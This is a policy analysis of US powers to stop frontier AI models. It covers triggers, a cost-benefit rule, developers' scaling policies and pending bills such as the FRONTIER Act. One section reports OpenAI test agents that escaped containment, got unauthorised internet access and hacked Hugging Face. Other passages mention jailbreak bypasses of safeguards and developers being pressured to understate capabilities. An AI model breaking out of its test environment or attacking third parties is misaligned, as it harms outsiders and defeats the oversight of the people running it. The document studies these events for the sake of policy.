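The order also conflicted with an American policy of selling AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump created an export programme that offers allies packages of hardware, software and models, and gives selected suppliers faster export licence reviews and priority for federal credit. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind that programme. He may be right, but his comment came six days after the order and doesn't show that foreign buyers pulled out. Cancelled contracts, or new contracts with guarantees against a shutdown, would be better evidence.

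Claims that customers are moving to Chinese models need similar care. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries may turn to Chinese suppliers, and RANE thinks the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from the transatlantic relations think tank CEPA, treats the shift as already happening, with European and Asian customers looking to "less erratic sources". Showing this would require figures on contracts or use from before and after the order. Even a clear increase could have another cause, because Chinese open-weight models already appealed to customers because of their low price.

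Woodward and Rogoyski support their prediction with the history of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. They argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make other countries build their own navigation systems, including Europe's Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The European governments that paid for Galileo were mostly close American allies, so friendly relations did not remove the incentive. Commercial satellites are a less certain precedent, because American export controls were only one of several reasons foreign manufacturers gained sales after 1999.

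Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than a navigation system. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier models, and the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. A country that spent heavily to catch up in 2026 could be well behind again by 2028. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend partial independence for most countries. Governments could negotiate guarantees of access, run downloadable models on their own computers and share the cost of larger projects with their neighbours.

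Chinese models would not give other countries complete security either, because Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next version. A country that wants reliable access may use both American and Chinese models, which would cost American companies some sales without driving them out of the market.

### Did AI investment fall?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* warned that slow regulation could have serious consequences for AI investment, which depends on the expectation that people will adopt the technology quickly. There is no good evidence yet that the June order reduced investment.

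The figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite predate the export order, so they can't show how investors reacted to it. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026. The May funding does show that investors were still willing to back Anthropic after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, although a judge had by then blocked most of the government's measures.

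A real effect might also be hard to detect. If Gulen and Ion's estimate applied to AI and policy uncertainty doubled, investment of $285.9 billion would fall by about $25 billion a year. That is less than half of what Anthropic raised in a single round, so the timing of one large deal could hide it. This is only a rough guide to scale, because Gulen and Ion studied capital spending rather than private fundraising, and nobody has measured how much more uncertain AI developers became.

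Timing also makes the effect hard to isolate. In their data, it kept growing for four or five quarters. If AI followed the same pattern, the low point after June 2026 would come in the summer or autumn of 2027. Investment could fall by then for unrelated reasons, since developers depend heavily on borrowing and investor confidence, and Americans increasingly oppose new data centres near their homes.

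Uncertainty could also cost developers money without reducing investment. In the opening example, the developer with a rival lost money by spending on projects that the government then restricted. For frontier developers, total investment may therefore be a less informative measure of the cost than the number of finished models they have to shelve, or the extra interest that lenders charge them for the risk of another order.

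## When should a government use these powers?

A restriction is worth imposing if the harm it prevents outweighs all the harm it does, including the uncertainty it creates for other companies. Officials usually have to judge this with poor evidence on both sides. They also need a trigger, meaning a fact or finding that permits or requires them to act. An early trigger gives them more time to prevent harm but less proof that the harm is real.

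### Five possible triggers

The amount of computing a company plans to use for training gives the earliest practical warning, because officials can learn it before the run starts. Only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year, so a rule based on computing doesn't affect most of the industry, as Belfield points out. Companies can avoid the rule by training just below the threshold or, as the techniques improve, by spreading a run across many small data centres. They can also give a finished model more time to work on each problem, which Barnett notes can raise its abilities without further training. A computing threshold may also cover a very large model that is harmless and miss a smaller one that is dangerous.

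How much those errors matter depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that if the developer only has to register the model, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. They would want a careful comparison of costs and benefits before a government limited how companies release their models.

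Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, and officials can still require it before release. Ideally, testers would give ordinary people the model and see whether they got further with a dangerous project than a group without it. Nobody can safely run that experiment with a real weapon, so testers use harmless substitutes or, more often, questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the first AI companies' safety policies and now works at Anthropic, suggests leaving a buffer by making protections compulsory when a model seems close to a dangerous ability, before it clearly has one.

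Tests can miss an ability that appears only when someone prompts the model more skilfully or gives it better tools. They can also raise a false alarm if the model has memorised the answers. A developer that wants a reassuring result can get one by putting little effort into the tests.

When a safeguard fails, officials can see what people can get from a model in practice. The failure may be discovered before anyone is hurt, though often only after the model's release. But safeguards fail on nearly every model. In 2024 Karnofsky described jailbreaking, in which users write prompts that get around a model's restrictions, as an unsolved problem, and Anthropic was still making much the same point when it objected to the June order. Officials would therefore have to ask how much a bypass reveals and how reliably it works. Developers can also limit the number of known failures by discouraging outsiders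 from looking for them. Many companies' terms of service forbid the probing this requires.

An incident is the most convincing trigger, but it usually comes later than the others. Using incidents as a trigger also gives companies a reason to conceal what went wrong. Casper and colleagues recall that after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Lawyers also commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing. Waiting for an incident is especially risky if the first one could be a catastrophe. Nine successful missions made engineers more confident in the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on its tenth. Regulators can also misread the first incident, as the FAA did when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash.

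Expert judgement can work at any stage and cover dangers that nobody has listed. It is also the easiest trigger to influence, because whoever chooses the experts can often predict their answer. Companies may not know how to satisfy the experts. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argued that even the Trump administration didn't seem to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the release of another model as capable as Mythos.

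### A rule for deciding

Suppose p is the probability that a model will cause a certain harm, H is the size of that harm, s is the share of it that a restriction would prevent, and C is the restriction's full cost. The government should restrict the model if

p × H × s > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (H × s).

If the restriction costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $50 billion harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (50 × 0.5), or 4 per cent. The table shows how the threshold changes.

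| Situation | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Restrict if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1 ÷ (50 × 0.5) | 4% |
| Nobody can repair the harm, which makes it ten times as costly | 1 ÷ (500 × 0.5) | 0.4% |
| Competitors offer the same capability, so the restriction prevents only 5% of the harm | 1 ÷ (50 × 0.05) | 40% |
| Competitors offer the same capability, but customers can switch easily, so the cost falls to $100 million | 0.1 ÷ (50 × 0.05) | 4% |
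| The government only makes the developer register the model, which costs $1 million and prevents 1% of the harm | 0.001 ÷ (50 × 0.01) | 0.2% |

The existence of competitors therefore doesn't always weaken the case for a restriction, because competitors can reduce its cost as well as its benefit. But the developer may bear most of the remaining cost, even if its customers are barely affected.

Experts will often disagree about the probability. Suppose half of a government's advisers put it at 1 per cent and the other half at 10 per cent, and officials have no reason to trust one group more. The average is 5.5 per cent, so restricting the model is worth 0.055 × 25 − 1, or $0.375 billion. If a test could show which group was right, the government would restrict the model only when the probability was 10 per cent. That policy is worth ½ × (0.10 × 25 − 1), or $0.75 billion. It would therefore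 be worth spending up to $375 million on the test, including the cost of any delay, as long as the harm doesn't happen in the meantime.

The test doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, meaning that each would cause the $50 billion harm unless someone intervened. A test that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones. Although most alarms would be false, a flagged model would have a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous, well above the 4 per cent threshold. A model that passed would have about a 0.2 per cent chance.

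Some researchers reject such calculations for the most extreme risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have written that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) is "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to learn from. Casper and colleagues quote them as opponents of acting on such guesses. The 4 per cent is not precise, but a government that refuses to estimate the probability must still decide whether to act. If it leaves the model alone, it is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. The rule at least helps identify what people disagree about. That may be the cost or the share prevented, which are both easier to study than the probability.

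A government can justify acting on weaker evidence when a developer's decision is irreversible, even if the potential harm is no larger. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that has a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous. A full restriction fails the rule. But a month's delay might cost only $100 million and let testers establish for certain whether the model is dangerous, so the government would need the full restriction in only 3 per cent of cases. The average gain would be 0.03 × (25 − 1) − 0.1, or $0.62 billion. The test loses most of its value once the weights are public, because a later restriction would prevent almost no harm. If the developer hosted the model instead, the government could test it while customers used it, and would risk only the harm that occurred during that month.

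### How much evidence is enough?

Karnofsky proposes settling the response before the evidence arrives. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model has a certain capability, it will delay release or training until certain protections are in place. His main example in the Carnegie Endowment paper is a model that could guide someone with a college education through making a weapon of mass destruction with perhaps $50,000 and six months. A company with such a model would have to ensure that determined users couldn't get that help and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model's weights.

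This approach appeals to people who disagree about when a danger will appear. Someone who expects it next year gets protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never appear gives up little more than the cost of some tests. The approach doesn't suit harms that build up from many small incidents, and it can't cover a danger nobody has thought of. But some protections, such as good security for model weights, would help against many dangers.

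By 2026 Karnofsky had come to think it was a mistake to expect a single line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping people build such weapons. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He also felt enormous pressure within Anthropic to conclude that a model lacked a dangerous ability, because the opposite conclusion could have required the company to pause on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the same perverse incentive.

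A legal requirement would solve part of this problem, since it would bind competitors too. Developers would still have a reason to understate what their models can do, so the government would need independent testers. The grey zone would remain, but officials could still act within it, because a risk that nobody can show to be high may still be well above 4 per cent.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong forum post, raises another objection. Someone writing such commitments in 2020 might have called for a pause if a model appeared to deceive people. Models have since appeared to do so, and no pause followed. The post concludes that companies should stop now. The same history could also mean that people are bad at choosing warning signs years in advance, in which case a law would need a way to replace them.

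Casper and colleagues think weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to quickly adopt rules about how developers do it, such as registration, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, because these produce evidence. Governments that wait for proof may never get it, since companies hold much of the information and some harms are hard to measure. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research before anyone regulated them.

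Critics fear that these reports will become the basis for heavier regulation. The paper argues that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence should influence policy. This argument therefore supports early reporting much more strongly than an early ban.

Supporters of evidence-based policy want stronger evidence for measures that are costly or hard to undo. In a 2024 article quoted by Casper and colleagues, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked that risks "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The best argument for this standard is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine or existing software. If a criminal could carry out the same attack without the model, restricting the model prevents little. Governor Newsom appealed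 to empirical evidence when he vetoed California's SB 1047.

These two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Many supporters of evidence-based policy also want testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for independent researchers, and some want governments to decide in advance how they would respond to particular findings. The camps mainly disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The decision rule partly supports both sides, because it requires strong evidence for a burdensome restriction with a small benefit and much less for a report that is easy to produce.

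Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions should be the main defence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they set a higher standard for measures that act on anticipated harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They wrote it before the June order, which fits all three descriptions fairly well.

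They argue that restrictions can gain only months, because downloadable models follow closely behind the restricted ones. A government that wanted longer would have to restrict downloadable models too, and perhaps research. They favor investing in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, by finding and repairing flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying people who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale that people can't match. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

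The weakness of this argument is that defenders may not have enough time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use a new model without the slow organisational changes that a hospital has to make, so a few months' head start might matter a great deal to the hospital. They concede that limiting access may help in the short run, and that the US government is not well known for the coordination that resilience needs. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the broader claim, from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that advanced AI will spread slowly. It predicts a profound jump in capabilities, which would give defenders less time to prepare for each new danger.

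Barnett worries that governments will wait until they can no longer act. He lists 15 developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Restrictions could also become politically impossible as hospitals, armies and businesses come to depend on AI. Nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so he recommends acting before there is a clear signal. For now, he mainly wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, make developers report what their models can do and hold talks with rival states.

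A government could always cite the risk of an invisible point of no return to justify one more precaution. It could also abuse the power to halt AI development. These objections are much stronger against a ban on training than against a register of chips. Like the month's delay in the earlier example, a register can be worthwhile even if the government will probably never use it to restrict anyone.

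### What developers say they would do

The leading developers have accepted in principle that they should delay some models. In 2024, according to Karnofsky, OpenAI's policy allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to keep developing only those rated "high" or lower. Google DeepMind said it would pause release or development, or add further safeguards, if a model reached a warning threshold before suitable protections were ready. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't meet its own safety standards in time. Each company decided for itself whether its models had reached its thresholds.

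In February, Anthropic (2026) published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer implies that the company would pause alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who led the revision, agrees that the public can't leave safety to the companies. Speaking for himself, he predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

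OpenAI did slow down five months later, in response to an incident rather than a capability threshold. After its models broke out of a test in July, it paused a major type of training on its latest models intended for release. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold and promised "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. It has not said what measurement would lead it to slow down again.

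### Which triggers would have worked in 2026?

The June order and OpenAI's July disclosure are useful cases for checking the triggers because they differ so much. The order restricted a public model after researchers bypassed its safeguards, while the disclosure concerned models under test that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The table shows when each trigger would probably have applied.

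| Trigger | Fable 5 | OpenAI's test models |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as for other frontier models | Before training, as for other frontier models |
| Tested capability | Before release, because of its hacking ability | During the kind of test that led to the break-in |
| Failed safeguard | By 11 June, when Amazon raised the bypass with officials | Late May, and again on 27 June |
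| Actual incident | Not at all, on the public evidence | 9 July, when an agent took control of a third party's application |
| Expert judgement | By 12 June, though government experts may have disagreed | 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test |

Computing thresholds would have put both companies on a register, but officials couldn't have used them to tell which model needed attention in a particular week. A capability test would have been more useful for Fable 5. Anthropic already knew that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, so a rule could have required independent testers to try to break the safeguards before the launch. If they had found Amazon's bypass then, Anthropic could have fixed it before any customer depended on the model.

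The benefit of switching off Fable 5 after its launch depends on which abilities the bypass unlocked. If Anthropic was right that other models could produce the same exploit, the order prevented almost none of the harm from that exploit, and even a high probability of harm would hardly have justified it. The order could have prevented a large share of the harm if the bypass also unlocked the wider abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's partners. More testing could have shown whether it did. The government could have left the model online during the tests, since it could still switch off a hosted model later, but it would have risked attacks in the meantime.

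Failed safeguards were the best warning of the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that agents were getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents got into Hugging Face's systems about two weeks later. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had not been running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

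Pausing the tests on 27 June would probably have prevented the break-in, but only if the pause had lasted until OpenAI understood the problem. The company did pause them in early July after the agents caused an outage, but it made repairs and restarted them, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. A government could have insisted on a longer pause, but nobody outside the company is known to have had the necessary information. To get it, the government would have needed a rule requiring developers to report safeguards that failed during internal tests, well before anyone was harmed.

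Most of the powers that governments have used or proposed would not have helped in this case. The model mainly responsible was for internal use, so delaying its release would have changed nothing. The danger came from capability testing, because OpenAI had lowered the safeguards to see what its models could do. Officials could have withdrawn GPT-5.6, a version of which played a smaller part in the break-in, but that would have harmed customers a great deal for little benefit. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings during the same kind of test.

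A government order to OpenAI would have added little by 21 July, when the company made its involvement public, because it was already stopping tests. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. An incident at one developer can therefore be a good reason to demand information from all of them, even if it doesn't justify stopping them all.

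OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for itself. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a sensible default for an internal test, which a company can easily restart. If the same rule applied to a public model with hundreds of millions of users, a single false alarm could cut off hospitals and businesses.

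An order that withdrew the best American models during an attack could also leave the people responding to it looking for a substitute. When Hugging Face was attacked, its defenders used a Chinese model running on their own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* attributes the switch to the guardrails on commercial models.

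## How should a law limit the power to stop a model?

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed four bills that would give officials a clear legal power to stop a frontier model. The bills differ in what officials must find before they act, who decides, and how soon a developer can challenge the decision. None has become law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

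### Four bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because developers would need approval to release an advanced model. Unlike the revised FRONTIER Act, led by Representative Lori Trahan, the SAFE AI Act would set binding federal safety standards. It is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use.

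The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop a model. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), developers would also have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, so that they can carry out an order.

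| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | What officials could do | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" in the July text | The commerce secretary in the July text | Suspend or restrict a model | The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act draft | An unacceptably dangerous model, or a serious and immediate danger | The commerce secretary | Block a release or order an emergency halt | States can adopt stronger rules |
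| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | The government, with a new Commerce regulator overseeing evaluations | Withhold approval | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Order a slowdown or a shutdown, depending on severity | The sponsors' announcement doesn't mention it |

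The July FRONTIER text is the most specific about penalties and appeals. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison. A developer could seek a hearing within the Commerce Department and later go to court. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties and due process but give no amounts or route of appeal (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The kill switch announcement mentions neither penalties nor appeals, and Hashim and colleagues don't discuss them for MONITOR.

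The SAFE AI Act would also regulate development more than the others. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI, the government's testing centre, could limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim for its losses. Liability doesn't require an official to decide in advance which model is dangerous, but it does little for people harmed in a disaster if the damages exceed what the developer can pay.

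A fifth proposal may come from the Senate, where a draft bill would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October its negotiators still seemed far from agreement (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). But the idea of an emergency power has support in both parties. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

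### What officials would have to find

Section 8 of the U.S. House version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July, would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan has since revised this version.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill also limits the kinds of incident that count. The model must:

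- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Heron, the fictional model that can attack water plants, would probably qualify, because contaminated water could injure far more than 50 people.

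The word "imminent" may do little to limit the power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present even if the harm is years away. A court might still give the word its ordinary meaning, but a secretary who wanted to act early would have a good argument that the definition allows it.

Anthropic's draft bill has a narrower trigger. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). FRONTIER would also cover a model that could help someone make nerve gas, which Anthropic's draft appears to leave out. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,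 argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The July FRONTIER text partly accounts for what people can already do without the model. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's defence in June, that rival models could write the same exploit, would therefore not qualify. The company could still argue that help from a downloadable model is "publicly available" and so doesn't count as help with a weapon.

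Section 8 would let the secretary restrict a model without weighing its benefits or the consequences of losing it. Of the terms in the decision rule p × H × s > C, the section covers only the probability (p) and size (H) of the harm, not the share of it that a restriction would prevent (s) or the losses the restriction would cause (C). A court might later find an order arbitrary if the secretary had ignored an obvious consequence, such as hospitals losing a system they relied on. The secretary could reduce such losses by restricting only certain users or uses. For example, an order might require Heron's developer to block only work on industrial control software. But section 8 doesn't require the narrowest order that would work.

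The power is also limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Officials could raise that threshold but could not lower it, even if training became more efficient.

### Acting first, then giving reasons

The secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, before the technical assessment was finished. Normally the developer would get a warning and a chance to respond and correct the fault before the order was issued. If the danger was too urgent for these steps, the secretary could skip them but would have to explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to correct the fault promptly after the order.

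A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must apply them and include the results. But Section 8 doesn't oblige the secretary to publish any methods, so an official who wanted more freedom could choose not to write them down.

Unlike Lutnick's June letter, both kinds of order must describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the restriction and identify a fix if there is one. The secretary must also lift an order, fully or partly, once the developer meets the conditions or the model no longer poses the risk. This would make it harder to hold back one model until its developer made promises about the next. A secretary could include such promises in the conditions, but would still have to lift the order if the current model no longer posed the risk.

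An order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by making a few changes to the model and renaming it. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them violate it, but not a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was acting alone.

### One order, day by day

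Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Heron's developer, and both sides use all the time they have.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy and the preliminary reasons |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the secretary's decision after the hearing |
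| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final order |
| 55 | If the developer sues on day 45, the court must have set a schedule |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

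A developer has a reason to request the hearing quickly, because a provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the decision, whichever comes first. If Heron's developer requested the hearing on day 1, it would have a decision by day 31, and the order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order replaced it. If it waited until day 8 or later, the order might still last until day 45. The developer could also fix Heron and ask the secretary to lift the order. If it added a filter and asked on day 5, the secretary would have to answer by day 19.

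At the hearing, the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" and give the developer all the information behind the order. But the secretary chooses the hearing officer and is responsible for the decision, so the hearing isn't an independent appeal.

If the secretary hadn't decided by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and no final order could follow. A clinical hold on a drug trial, by contrast, continues even if the FDA misses its deadline. The secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The Interior Department in effect did this with its drilling ban in 2010.

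Ordinary court review would be available only after the final order. The June 2026 shutdown lasted 18 days, so under this timetable it could have ended before any such review and before the secretary had to decide the hearing. If the secretary withdrew a provisional order or let it lapse, and issued no final order, ordinary review would never take place.

After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The judges could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but it would stay in force during the case unless they suspended it.

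Under an exception, a developer could go to court at once to claim that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A claim that officials had punished the developer for its speech might not qualify, because it would challenge one order rather than the law. The developer could argue that section 8 was unconstitutional as officials had applied it, but a dispute about whether the court could hear that argument might take up much of the 45 days.

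### Closing off other routes

Under the July text, federal officials, including the president, could use only section 8 to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. They could not use another law for this purpose unless it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could ask the Washington court to block an order that broke this rule.

The clause would stop Commerce from choosing export law just to avoid the extra work section 8 requires. It is weak because it depends on the government's reason for acting. A future secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and say the order was unrelated to a catastrophe on the scale section 8 covers. A judge would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one, probably with little evidence of what officials had discussed.

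The clause might also cover informal pressure, since it applies to "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. If an official phoned OpenAI and asked it to delay a release because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the company could argue the request was unlawful. But a company that was afraid to refuse might also be afraid to sue.

### What the revision changed

The clearest change in Trahan's revision concerns state law. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. States could still have protected children, regulated companies that use AI and applied general laws. They might also have been able to ban unreasonably dangerous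 releases, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas.

The revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws. Supporters of the July version had wanted one national standard. In the announcement by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters contrasted that version's uniform rules with a patchwork across fifty states. Critics thought a national standard didn't justify overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far but judged that its sweeping limits on state law made it harmful overall. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged senators to let states go beyond federal rules.

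Obernolte, the Republican co-leader of the earlier version, hasn't formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan is still talking to him. The revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models and still relies on independent verification organisations to evaluate them. Hashim and colleagues don't discuss the bill's timetable for orders or its rules on court review, so the July procedure may have changed.

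### Protection against political abuse

A safeguard slows an emergency order only if officials must complete it before the order takes effect. Advance notice, a chance to correct the fault and a technical assessment can each take days or weeks, so the July text lets the secretary postpone them. Court review and reports to Congress do not delay the order if it stays in force while they take place.

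The July text provides the public disclosure and judicial review that the Center for American Progress wants, but rather late. Congress would learn of a provisional order within three days, but the secretary would not have to publish it. If the order lapsed, the public might hear of it only from the developer or a member of Congress. Announcing every order on the first day, with the dangerous details removed, would not delay the restriction.

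Earlier court review wouldn't delay an order either. Congress could let a judge decide within a week whether there was some evidence of the danger the law requires, leaving the full case for later. The NTSB's five-day review of emergency orders against pilots and airlines is a possible model. A judge might lift a justified order because officials hadn't finished gathering evidence. The early record of the NTSB's review suggests this risk may be small, but also that such a review might not protect many companies.

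The July text gives the final decision to the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. The bill would create an under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary must consult but can overrule. Requiring the under secretary's agreement might delay an order by only a few hours, but it would be a weak check on a determined administration because the secretary appoints the under secretary. A board with members from both parties would be more independent. It would also be slower, unless one member could approve a provisional order and the full board reviewed it within days.

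MONITOR's approval requirement would create a different opportunity for abuse. An official could hold back a model by leaving its application unanswered, without giving the reasons that an emergency order requires. A deadline after which a model counts as approved would prevent this, though a busy agency might then let a dangerous model through unexamined.

Published standards would help under any of the bills, because a company could compare its treatment with a rival's. That comparison is hard now because the administration's testing framework is secret, and Conner's questions about it include who has a copy. Officials could write the standards before an emergency, so using them need not add much time during one.

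### Rivals and evaluators

A competitor can influence officials by reporting a danger in another company's model. Such reports may be useful, and Amazon's may have been. The July text protects the developer by giving it all the information behind the order before its hearing, so it can test the claim and see who made it. This causes no delay at first, but section 8 states no exception for classified evidence. Officials might leave their best evidence out of the case to avoid handing it over. Congress could instead let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence.

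Evaluators could also become too close to the companies they assess. Under the July text, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. The risk of losing the licence would be the main deterrent, because the organisation would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

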